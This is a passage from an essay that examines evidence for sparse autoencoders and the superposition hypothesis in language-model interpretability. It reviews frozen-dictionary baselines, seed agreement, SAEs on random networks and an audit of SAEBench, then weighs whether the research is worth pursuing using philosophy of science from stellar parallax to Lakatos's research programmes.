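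When all features were equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, which Korznikov and colleagues think leaves less room for alternative solutions. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So a dictionary that explains about 71% of the variance could have found 7% of the features or 43%.

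The other experiment used real activations, mainly from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, where nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and compared them with three handicapped kinds:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training can only adjust when each latent fires and how strongly.
- The frozen encoder has random weights that determine what each latent responds to. Training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the directions.
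- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can move them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They then ran the usual tests. For interpretability, one language model writes a short description of a latent from text that activates it, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages will activate the latent. Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant latent can sort texts by some concept, such as language or sentiment. Causal editing replaces some of the latents in a sentence about Paris with those for Tokyo, then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

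The headline results were 0.87 for a frozen dictionary against 0.90 for a trained one on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures pick the best frozen dictionary for each test, and no single one did this well throughout. The scores for the BatchTopK design were:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
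| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Training does make a measurable difference. Across two models and three layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The frozen encoder also did worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

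The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and 0.6 with some feature of the network, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its latents could therefore have learned a good deal. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to a feature from 0.6 to about 0.31, causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. Most of the performance on these two tests therefore doesn't require a latent to point along a feature. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

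### Why the scores are not probabilities

An interpretability score of 0.90 means that a language model guessed correctly on 90% of passages, averaged over a sample of latents. It isn't the probability that a true dictionary passes some test, so dividing 0.90 by 0.87 to get 1.03 doesn't produce a likelihood ratio.

To turn a score into a likelihood ratio, one needs to know how much scores vary among true dictionaries and among false ones, not just the averages. Suppose that true dictionaries averaged 0.90 and false ones 0.87, and that scores in each group followed a bell curve. If both standard deviations were 0.01, a score of 0.90 would be about 90 times as likely from a true dictionary as from a false one, which is very strong evidence. If both were 0.05, the ratio would be only about 1.2, which is almost no evidence.

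A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a dictionary known to contain a language model's own features. The frozen dictionaries give some idea of what a false dictionary can score. The trained dictionaries can't stand in for true ones, because the tests were supposed to settle whether they are true. A true dictionary might score 0.99 on interpretability, in which case 0.90 would be a bad sign. It might also score 0.80, if some of the network's features are hard for people to describe.

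The frozen-baseline study removes the usual reason for thinking that the likelihood ratios for the four claims are large, which is that a dictionary without the network's features would be very unlikely to do so well. The study doesn't show what any of those ratios are.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a network has one set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained in the same way should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize overall similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings,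 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

For a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but the closest partner available in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

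The agreement figures depend a lot on the set-up. SAEs with the older ReLU design agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared only decoder directions and found 52–54% agreement for GPT-2 but only 9–11% for Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement also depends on the training text. For Pythia 2.8B, it was 29% when the SAEs trained on text the model had generated, and 13% when they trained on a collection of instructions unlike the model's own training data. Some of the low figures may come from short training runs, since Cho and colleagues used at most 150 million tokens, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement rises with longer training.

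SAEs could agree on few latents even if every latent were a real feature. If a network had a million features and each SAE found a random 131,000 of them, two SAEs would agree on only about 13% of their latents. But larger dictionaries should then agree more, because each would cover more of the features, and Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less. This isn't decisive, because the extra latents in a larger dictionary may go to rare features that SAEs learn less reliably. The results do show that a single SAE of this kind doesn't give the full list of a network's features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is better seen as one useful way of dividing up activation space.

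High agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds wouldn't confirm that they had recovered the true features either. Whatever the seed, the loss favors merging two features that usually occur together, so the SAEs could all learn the same direction even though it matches neither feature.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, to test whether the usual scores would distinguish them from trained networks. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the random networks had their weights from before training, while others had their trained weights replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. As a control, they also gave the trained model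 fresh noise in place of each token, so that even repeated tokens produced different inputs.

The random networks usually scored much closer to the trained ones than to the control on interpretability and reconstruction. They were most similar to the trained ones in the largest model. In the small models, the trained network scored noticeably better, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

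The likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. Each word enters as the same vector every time, and random layers scramble that vector without destroying it. An SAE can then find a latent that fires on one word, and a language model can easily describe that latent. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. An average interpretability score does not detect this difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim to have shown that SAEs capture only what a random network contains.

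Other tests easily distinguish trained networks from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and others of a network trained on records of chess games, where the state of the board is known exactly. Predictions of the board from an SAE's latents scored 0.85 for the trained network and 0.01 for a random one of the same design. This is much stronger evidence than a good interpretability score, because an SAE for a network that had learned nothing about chess would have been very unlikely to score so high. But such a test can easily mislead. At the first layer, where the network had little information about the board, the score was still 0.52, because many pieces are still on their starting squares and guessing that they haven't moved is often right. When the researchers left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01.

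The chess result supports the claim that the latents carry information the network learned, but it does not show whether they match the network's own units. A simple linear classifier scored even higher than the latents, at 0.98.

### Testing the tests

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of sparse autoencoder tests.

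The simplest check was to run each test five times on the same dictionary, changing only the random seed. For probing with a single latent, scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Trained and frozen dictionaries differ by only 0.03 on that test, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three training runs. The other tests ranged from very consistent to nearly useless. In one setting of Targeted Probe Perturbation, which measures whether removing certain latents damages one classifier more than its neighbours, the average score was 0.094 and the smallest meaningful difference was 0.083.

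Chanin then trained four versions of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably told the versions apart, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different version scored best with each of the three seeds. This matters for the field's progress because researchers usually choose between designs based on differences this small.

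In the most revealing check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, with hierarchies and correlations like those one might expect in language. Chanin also wrote a perfect dictionary by hand, with the correct directions and activations. No dictionary for language models is known to be true in this way. The perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on Spurious Correlation Removal, which measures how far one can remove a bias from a classifier by deleting latents. At some settings of this test, better dictionaries got lower scores. Targeted Probe Perturbation scores at the standard setting had no correlation with how well a dictionary matched the true directions. On real activations, both scores also got worse as training went on, at least at some settings. Chanin recommends that people stop using both metrics.

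Sparse probing did better, with scores that rose and fell with the true quality of the dictionaries. A version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable test in the audit. But with 16 latents per concept, nearly every trained dictionary detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99, even though the dictionaries' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A score that high therefore can't distinguish the best of these dictionaries from the worst.

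Chanin could not check interpretability or causal editing in this way. Both need real language, and artificial activations have none.

### What this means for the four claims

These tests bear least on the packing claim, that real networks store features in superposition. In the synthetic experiment, the features were in superposition by construction, and three of the four SAE designs still missed more than 90% of them. If SAEs fail this often when the claim is true, their failure on a language model is weak evidence against it.

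A successful SAE also doesn't establish packing. The number of latents isn't evidence, because the experimenter chooses it, and a good sparse reconstruction can occur without packed features. Heap and colleagues fed Gaussian noise, which contains no features, through a small random network and found that SAEs could reconstruct the output nearly as sparsely as when the input was in superposition. To establish packing, researchers would have to show that a layer carries more separately readable features than it has dimensions, which requires an independent way to identify the features.

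The results bear much more directly on the recovery claim, that trained dictionaries find the network's own features. They show that good scores on reconstruction, interpretability and probing are weak evidence for this claim, and that a single dictionary doesn't contain all of the network's features. A more modest claim, that some of a dictionary's latents are features of the network, is consistent with these results. It is fairly plausible for common features, which were the ones SAEs found in the synthetic data. But we can't tell from these tests which latents are features of the network.

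Most of the tests don't check the use claim, that the network computes with the features found, because they don't change anything inside the network and measure the effect. Causal editing does, so it is the right kind of test, but a soft-frozen dictionary does as well on it as a trained one. The test involves learning which latents to swap, and more than 70,000 directions are probably enough to build a suitable change to the activation, almost regardless of what the directions are. A successful edit shows that this part of the activation affects the output, but not that the network treats the individual latents as units.

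Intervention results can also be unstable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied circuits, the sub-networks that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour. The measured causal effect of a component varied widely between inputs of the same kind, and a new sample of inputs often produced a substantially different circuit. These circuits consist of the network's own parts rather than SAE latents, but anyone who tests the use claim by intervention will face the same problem. Studies of whether SAEs beat simpler methods at practical tasks don't settle the use claim either, because a false description of a network can be more helpful for such tasks than a true one.

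People often judge completeness, the claim that nearly everything in the activations consists of such features, by explained variance, which measures how much of the activation a dictionary can rebuild. Treating that amount as the share that consists of features assumes the recovery claim. A soft-frozen dictionary explains 79% of the variance, and SAEs on synthetic data explained 71% after finding fewer than a tenth of the features. A low figure is also inconclusive, because the missing part could be features that this particular SAE failed to learn.

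### Stellar parallax

Astronomers were once in a similar position. If the Earth goes around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over a year, an effect called parallax. In the late sixteenth century Tycho Brahe, the best observer before the telescope, measured star positions to within about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. He found no parallax and counted this against a moving Earth.

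The stars' parallax was far too small for Tycho to see. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel reported in a letter to John Herschel that the star 61 Cygni had a parallax of 0.3136 arcseconds, about 190 times smaller than Tycho's limit of one arcminute (60 arcseconds).

A star with a parallax of one arcminute is about 3,400 times as far away as the Sun, so Tycho's null result ruled out a moving Earth combined with stars closer than that. By Bessel's figure, 61 Cygni is nearly 660,000 times as far away as the Sun. How strongly the null result counted against a moving Earth depended on how likely such distant stars seemed. Tycho had reason to doubt them, because stars looked to him like small discs, and a star that far away would have to be enormous to look that large. But the discs were an illusion produced by the eye and the atmosphere.

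A failed SAE likewise rules out only the joint claim that the network stores its features in superposition and that they are of a kind this SAE would have found. To say what the failure rules out, we need to know how sensitive the SAE is, as historians know that Tycho could not detect angles smaller than one arcminute. The synthetic experiments offer initial evidence, suggesting that failing to find a common feature is some evidence against it, while failing to find a rare one is very weak evidence.

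The search for parallax also produced a misleading positive result. In the 1720s James Bradley looked for the parallax of the star Gamma Draconis and found a clear yearly shift of about 20 arcseconds. The theory of parallax predicted exactly when the shift should occur, and the star was furthest out of place at the wrong time of year, so he could tell that it wasn't parallax. The cause was the Earth's motion combined with the finite speed of light. Superposition doesn't yet make nearly as specific a prediction about language models. Other explanations also predict interpretable latents and good reconstructions. Some researchers are now trying to state testable theories of features, as in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026).

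The parallel is limited because Tycho could not get any closer to the stars, whereas anyone who has a model can see all of its weights. Researchers can read every activation exactly, run the same input as often as they like, and change any number to see what happens. They can also build networks whose features they know, or scramble a trained network and compare the results. But unlike Bessel, who knew what he was looking for, interpretability researchers have not agreed on what would make a direction one of the network's own features. Until they do, it will be hard to design a test that dictionaries without those features would fail. A larger SAE won't necessarily help in the way that a better telescope did, because the problem is not the instrument's sensitivity.

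Astronomers had to wait more than two centuries for good enough instruments, but many of the controls that interpretability needs can be run now with little compute. Each dictionary in the frozen-baseline study, with or without random parts, took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

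## What makes an unconfirmed theory worth pursuing

Control experiments that take little work need little justification. Superposition and sparse dictionaries need more, because researchers have put years of work into them. Since nobody has confirmed the central claims, that justification has to come from what the work may yet produce. According to Whitt's *Theory Pursuit* (1990), Edward Frankland, one of the chemists who used the atomic theory without accepting it, called it "a useful ladder". Whitt also describes how Jacobus van 't Hoff rejected the kinetic-molecular theory, which explains heat and gas pressure by the motion of molecules. In the 1880s he decided that its results so far barely paid the 4% interest then current, so it was not worth pursuing. The theory later became part of the foundations of physics, which shows that even a first-rate chemist can badly misjudge whether a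 theory is worth pursuing.

A theory is pursuit-worthy if it deserves further research, judged by weighing the expected gains against the resources required. Duerr and Fischer distinguish an absolute sense from a comparative one. A theory is worth pursuing in the absolute sense if the likely gains justify the resources, whatever else researchers might do instead. It is worth pursuing in the comparative sense if it offers a better balance of gains and resources than a particular alternative. Arguments about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can confuse the two. Evidence that SAEs miss many of a network's features doesn't show that another method is a better use of the same effort. Even if another method is better, SAEs could still be worth pursuing in the absolute sense.

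### Rate of progress

Laudan separated pursuit from acceptance and proposed a criterion for pursuit, which Moser (1991) explains in detail in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*. The criterion applies to research traditions, which are families of theories that share assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it. A tradition's problem-solving effectiveness is the total of the empirical problems its current theories solve, weighted by importance, minus its anomalies and its conceptual problems, such as vagueness or conflict with other well-founded theories. Its rate of progress is how fast its effectiveness has been rising. Laudan held that it is "always rational to pursue" a tradition that is progressing faster than its rivals.

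Under Laudan's rule, a new idea can be worth pursuing before it is as effective as an established one. Suppose that over ten years an old tradition has gone from 50 to 52 on some scale of effectiveness, and a new one from 2 to 12. The old tradition is still much the better one to accept, but it is rational to work on the new one because it is improving faster.

Duerr and Fischer object to Laudan's rule with the case of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists worked on it intensively from 1915 until the late 1920s, with impressive results. Between about 1925 and 1955 the theory stagnated and drifted out of the mainstream, before the number of researchers and their output recovered. If a theory had to progress quickly to be worth pursuing, general relativity would not have been worth working on during the quiet decades. This doesn't refute Laudan's rule, which states only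 a sufficient condition. But the case does show that the rate of progress depends partly on how many people are working on a theory. A large group of researchers can solve problems quickly even if each of them achieves little.

Moser objects that a tradition can improve its score with ad hoc repairs, narrow hypotheses each designed to fit one problem. Lakatos's criterion is stricter about such repairs because it requires successful new predictions. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (Von Eckardt, 1990) also criticises the rule, with particular attention to a controversy at the time over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. Such controversies are a problem for Laudan because people who think a tradition is misguided usually also deny that it has solved the problems its supporters say it has.

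### Fertility and potential coherence

Other philosophers look at a theory's potential more than its recent record. In *Indices of Theory Promise*, Whitt proposes several signs of promise that scientists might consult. According to a summary by the philosopher Jamie Shaw, quoted in the blog post *What Should We Do in Science?*, Whitt considers an idea worth pursuing if it is empirically fertile and conceptually viable. Roughly, this means that the idea keeps suggesting new things to observe or try, and that its concepts are clear enough to work with.

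In *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?*, Nolan considers several meanings of fertility and argues that we want each kind only for the sake of some more basic virtue. If so, someone who praises a theory for being both explanatory and fertile may be counting one merit twice. Fertility could still be a useful sign of a more basic virtue, because researchers can see that a theory keeps suggesting experiments well before they can tell which virtue is responsible.

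Šešelja and Straßer (2014) judge whether a theory is worth pursuing by its potential coherence. In Shaw's summary, this has four parts: potential explanatory power, potential consistency, potential inferential density (many logical connections among the theory's claims) and a programmatic character (roughly, a plan for developing the theory). They ask only for potential because new theories are often inconsistent and full of gaps. They want such theories because accepted ones sometimes fail, and science copes better with a crisis if it already has alternatives.

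Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, points out that effort spent preparing for a crisis is wasted if none comes. He allows that a crisis might be serious enough to prepare for even if it is unlikely, so this objection limits the argument without defeating it. Duerr and Fischer's objection seems stronger. They argue that a criterion that admits only future candidates for acceptance would exclude toy models worth studying, such as the Ising model. By the same reasoning, it would exclude the toy networks of 2022.

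### Obligations, prohibitions and costs

In *Sins of Inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2021) start from how people criticise research. They treat research as a practice of asking and answering questions, governed by norms. A critic can object that researchers neglected an obligation or did something prohibited, and according to Virmajoki the relevant considerations are moral as well as epistemic. DiMarco and Khalifa want politicians, activists and the wider public to be able to hold scientists to account in this way. This is an advantage, because an outsider who can't estimate how promising a theory is may still notice that a research group skipped an obvious control.

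Duerr and Fischer doubt that DiMarco and Khalifa's list of obligations and prohibitions helps with choosing between projects. Nearly every project has some fault, and the list doesn't help a funder decide which of two faulty projects to support. DiMarco and Khalifa do consider weighing criticisms, but Duerr and Fischer reply that obligations and prohibitions are usually too categorical to weigh. The two pairs also disagree about the role of scientists' abilities. DiMarco and Khalifa make obligations depend on what scientists are capable of, whereas Duerr and Fischer treat a missing skill as a drawback whose size depends on the resources needed to learn it.

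Duerr and Fischer's own criterion, which they trace to Peirce, compares the benefits of pursuing an idea with the mental effort required. The benefits include the theoretical virtues the idea is likely to have, such as accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to unify separate phenomena. Researchers may also gain by-products, such as better techniques of measurement or calculation, even if the idea fails. Some virtues reduce the effort, because a simple theory is easier to work with and a theory that resembles a familiar one lets researchers borrow existing methods. An evaluator has to judge how likely the idea is to have each virtue and how much each virtue matters.

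The weak point of this account is that Duerr and Fischer leave the weights to the evaluator. They suggest that evaluators adjust the weights until they fit both their general views about science and their judgements of admired theories, such as general relativity or the modern synthesis in evolutionary biology. They accept that careful people may still disagree. Virmajoki describes such a disagreement over the Future Circular Collider, a proposed particle accelerator. Sabine Hossenfelder thinks it costs too much for its chance of a discovery, while Michela Massimi defends it based on a different view of scientific progress.

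Deciding how much weight to give each theoretical virtue is even harder in interpretability. The field has few achievements that everyone admires, and the virtues of good physical theories may not be those of good theories about trained networks. Duerr and Fischer also don't consider money, though they think the same approach could cover it.

### A long shot and a safer bet

Nyrup's formula for the value of pursuing a hypothesis ignored costs. An invented example with two projects shows what difference they make:

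| Project | Chance of success | Gain if it succeeds | By-product if it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 80% | 10 | 1 | 4 |

The expected gains, before costs, are

A: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5

B: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2

Both projects have gains that exceed their costs, so both are worth pursuing in the absolute sense. Which one ranks higher depends on whether we subtract the costs from the gains or divide the gains by the costs. Subtracting ranks A first, with a net gain of 6.5 compared with 4.2 for B. Dividing ranks B first, with 2.05 units of gain per unit of cost compared with about 1.8 for A.

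Which measure to use depends on the budget. A group with 8 units to spend and no good projects besides A and B should choose A. But if it can find a second project as good as B, that project and B will together cost the same 8 units and have a net gain of 8.4, more than A's. With only 4 units, the group can't afford A. Gain per unit of cost is the better guide when money is short and good small projects are easy to find.

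Calculating net gain also requires a common unit for knowledge and effort, which nobody has. If effort is worth twice as much as the example assumes, the effort values become 16 and 8, so A's net gain is −1.5 and B's is 0.2. The ratio of gain to effort halves for both projects, so their order by that ratio stays the same.

Project A can be the better choice even though it will probably fail. But this depends heavily on the by-product. If failure produced nothing in either case, the net gains would be 2 for A and 4 for B, and B would be better on both measures. Working on an improbable theory is therefore much easier to justify if researchers can say beforehand what they would learn from its failure. Particle physicists could do this for the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, because they expected to learn a great deal whether the experiments found the particle or excluded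 it. Duerr and Fischer cite this as an example of a "no-lose theorem", an argument that a project will produce a substantial gain whatever the outcome.

The comparison is also sensitive to A's 10% chance of success. Below about 7.6%, B scores higher on both measures, and above 12%, A does. Nobody can estimate the probability of a theory about neural networks that precisely, so this kind of calculation can't settle which one to fund, but it can show people which assumptions they disagree about.

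### Can anyone justify a criterion in advance?

All of these criteria rely on what scientists already know. Shaw, drawing on Feyerabend, argues that this may make them self-defeating. As Virmajoki presents the argument, we judge a theory's promise by standards that come from accepted knowledge, but research can overturn that knowledge and the standards along with it. The right standards would then be the ones we have after the research, so we could tell only in retrospect whether it was worth doing. Galileo's research conflicted with the accepted knowledge of his time, so a criterion that required agreement with that knowledge would have ruled it out.

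Something similar has happened on a small scale in interpretability. In 2023 and 2024, good reconstructions and interpretable latents looked like signs that SAEs were promising. Later research showed that dictionaries with random parts can do almost as well on several of the usual tests, so those results are now weaker evidence for SAEs.

Shaw thinks criteria can make research more efficient in some contexts, and that in some contexts people can predict aspects of the future of science with some success. On this view, a funder may reasonably apply a criterion where such predictions are available, but nobody can justify a criterion that every new idea must meet.

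Virmajoki points out that Shaw's challenge assumes radical changes in scientific knowledge, which may not come. He also argues that we can often judge whether research is worth doing without predicting its result. Nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but we can expect the large fusion experiments to be good enough to tell us. Similarly, people could see that the experiments with frozen dictionaries would be informative without knowing how well the dictionaries would score. It is much harder to predict whether "feature" is the right concept for describing networks, or what research would show that it isn't. Shaw's challenge is strongest against a funder who demands a favourable forecast before supporting work on a question like that.

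### Superposition and sparse dictionaries judged separately

Superposition is a theory about networks, and sparse dictionaries are a method for studying them. Laudan's distinction was about theories, but Fischer argues that we can also assess whether experiments are worth pursuing, and it seems reasonable to do the same for methods. Superposition and sparse dictionaries fare differently on most of the criteria.

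Dictionaries progressed much faster at first than work on superposition. Within a year, researchers went from applying dictionaries to a one-layer model to applying them to a commercial one, while work on superposition produced no comparable series of results about real networks. Superposition still gets credit for explaining polysemantic neurons, because for Laudan a theory can solve a problem whether or not it is true. How well dictionaries have done since 2024 depends partly on what counts as an anomaly. Laudan counts an unsolved problem as an anomaly only if some rival has solved it. Different seeds produce different dictionaries, but this is an anomaly only if another method finds stable features.

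Superposition and dictionaries do about equally well by Whitt's criterion. Superposition led to new predictions and a link with compressed sensing, and dictionaries gave researchers millions of latents to examine and edit. Neither does well on conceptual viability, because both depend on the notion of a feature, which is still unsettled.

Superposition and dictionaries differ more clearly in potential coherence. Superposition would explain a good deal if it were real, whereas a dictionary alone explains much less. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. Dictionaries also have a consistency problem, because two different dictionaries can't both be the complete list of a network's features. But they have the more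 definite research programme. Anyone with a model and a graphics processor can train an SAE and try to improve on it, whereas researchers still lack an agreed way to establish superposition in a real network.

Applying DiMarco and Khalifa's model means examining the questions that researchers ask. "Does this layer represent more features than it has dimensions?" is a reasonable question once someone has defined a feature. "What are this network's features?" presupposes a single correct list, and SAEs trained with different seeds disagree, which is a reason to doubt that they are finding one. Researchers who ask the second question are arguably obligated to check that presupposition, and to compare their dictionary with a partly random one, before they report an answer. This argument counts against reports that leave out these controls, but not against training SAEs.

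Whether dictionaries are worth the effort depends on the aim. Training SAEs to find all of a network's own features is like project A, because success would be very valuable but looks unlikely on present evidence. Much of the reason to try is therefore the by-products, such as better tests. Training SAEs to find only some of the more common features is closer to project B.

Superposition is easy to study in toy networks, but nobody knows how much work it would take to confirm it in a language model, because that requires an independent way to identify features. Confirming it would be useful even if SAEs failed completely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation of a network into a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. They report that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, which have additional noise from superposition.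 A better theory of superposition might help with that.

### Do explanatory virtues mark truth or only promise?

Two research teams studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and proposed explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. To give researchers a principled way to choose in such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect virtues from four philosophical accounts of explanation and give most of them a mathematical definition. They define an explanatory virtue as a reliable indicator of truth, so if they are right, an explanation's virtues are reasons to accept it as well as to work on it. Duerr and Fischer list many of the same virtues as signs that a theory is promising, and leave open whether they are anything more.

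Their own definitions help to decide which virtues can do this. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an explanation E after seeing some data is

P(E | data) = P(E) × P(data | E) / P(data)

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call P(data | E) the accuracy of an explanation E. If two explanations are equally probable before the data, the more accurate one is more probable afterward, so accuracy is evidence of truth. They also list "theoretical" virtues, which an explanation has regardless of what anyone observes. These can affect its probability only through P(E), its probability before the data.

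Two of their virtues, unification and co-explanation, show the difference. Suppose that under explanation E₁, two results either both occur or both fail to occur, with a 50% chance of each. Under E₂, the results are independent and each has a 50% chance. We know before running any experiment that E₁ is more unified, and this makes it easy to test. If both results then occur, the odds of E₁ against E₂ double, because that outcome had a probability of 0.5 under E₁ and 0.25 under E₂. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this success in explaining observed results together co-explanation, and it is evidence for E₁. Unification alone is not evidence, because E₁ would have been just as unified if only one result had occurred, which would have refuted it.

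The same reasoning applies to precision, the degree to which an explanation makes definite predictions. The claim that every feature is a single direction is more precise than the claim that every feature lies in some low-dimensional space. It can't be more probable, because it is a special case of the second claim, but it is easier to refute. Fruitfulness is the probability of future data given the explanation. Before the data arrive, we can only hope that an explanation is fruitful. Afterwards, a good fit is strong evidence for the explanation if its rivals made the data unlikely, and nobody could have adjusted the explanation to fit data they didn't yet have.

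Philosophers disagree most about simplicity. Some think it is merely convenient, while others think it is a guide to truth, including Samuel Schindler, whom Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite in support. SAEs give some reason for caution, since their training loss can favour a merged latent that is simpler but wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that much depends on how one measures simplicity. They favour an SAE design that minimises description length in bits instead of the number of active latents. They say this avoids unwanted feature splitting, gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and ensures a unique answer. That would be a real improvement, but the answer could still be wrong.

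Another virtue on their list is being hard to vary, which means that no small change to an explanation would improve its balance between accuracy and complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that SAE explanations often lack this virtue, partly because some latents barely affect the model's output and are effectively free parameters, and partly because researchers enlarge dictionaries without clear justification. But an explanation that is hard to vary may still be false. SAE training moves toward a point where no small change improves a similar balance, between reconstruction error and sparsity, and different seeds lead to different dictionaries. Two dictionaries could therefore both be hard to vary and still give conflicting accounts of the network's features.

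Philosophers have mostly had to use the history of science to argue about whether simpler theories are more likely to be true, but it offers few cases and people dispute how to interpret them. Interpretability researchers could test simplicity and the other virtues directly. They can build networks whose mechanisms they know, collect competing explanations of each one, and count how often the simpler or more unified explanation is true. If it usually is, they would have some reason to accept simple or unified explanations of networks whose mechanisms nobody designed. Without such results, simplicity and unification are better reasons for testing an explanation than for relying on it.

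## Progressive and degenerating research programmes

We can judge how simple or unified an explanation is from its current form. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, thought it more important to look at how a theory changes when it runs into problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his account as a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science. Popper required scientists to be willing to say in advance what observation would refute their theory.

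### Why a single theory is the wrong thing to judge

On the simplest version of Popper's view, scientists should drop a theory when it conflicts with a well-supported observation. But an observation rarely conflicts with one theory alone. Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gives the example of a thread that should break under any weight above 1 pound. Someone hangs a 2-pound iron weight on it, and the thread holds. The prediction relied on the law that threads break when loaded beyond their strength, and on figures for this thread's strength and the weight. A defender of the law can say that a hidden magnet helped hold the weight up, that the thread was damp and damp threads are stronger, that the scales were wrong or, more desperately, that it was a "superthread".

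All of these replies save the law, but some are better because they also make new predictions. If damp strengthened the thread, the same thread should break under 2 pounds once it is dry, which nobody has checked yet. Calling it a superthread makes no new prediction if the word only means a thread that didn't break when it should have.

To tell a good repair from a bad one, then, we have to compare the theory before the repair with the theory after it. In his long essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), Lakatos therefore appraised a series of theories, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Each deals with some anomaly, an observation that didn't fit its predecessor, while keeping what the predecessor got right. He set two conditions for progress:

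- The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some new fact that its predecessor did not.
- It is empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of these predictions.

A series is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. Every revision has to add predictions, but confirmations are needed only occasionally. The damp-thread theory meets the theoretical condition as soon as someone states it, and the empirical condition when someone dries the thread and it breaks.

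### Core, belt and heuristics

A research programme is a series of theories that share a set of assumptions, which Lakatos called the hard core. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict anything, astronomers also need auxiliary assumptions, such as the masses and positions of the planets and how the atmosphere bends light. Lakatos called these the protective belt. The core is irrefutable only by the researchers' decision. When a prediction fails, they follow the programme's negative heuristic, which is to leave the core alone and change something in the belt.

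The positive heuristic is a rough plan for developing the belt. As Lakatos tells it, Newton began with one point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. He then let both move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, and replaced the points with balls. After that he made the balls spin, let the planets pull on one another, and finally allowed them to bulge.

Theoretical problems, rather than observations, prompted the early steps. A fixed sun contradicts Newton's third law, because the planet must pull back on the sun, and a point with mass would have infinite density. Newton knew his first models were false and had a good idea of how he would replace them. A researcher with a plan like this can ignore many anomalies for a while, since the plan already includes changes that may resolve them.

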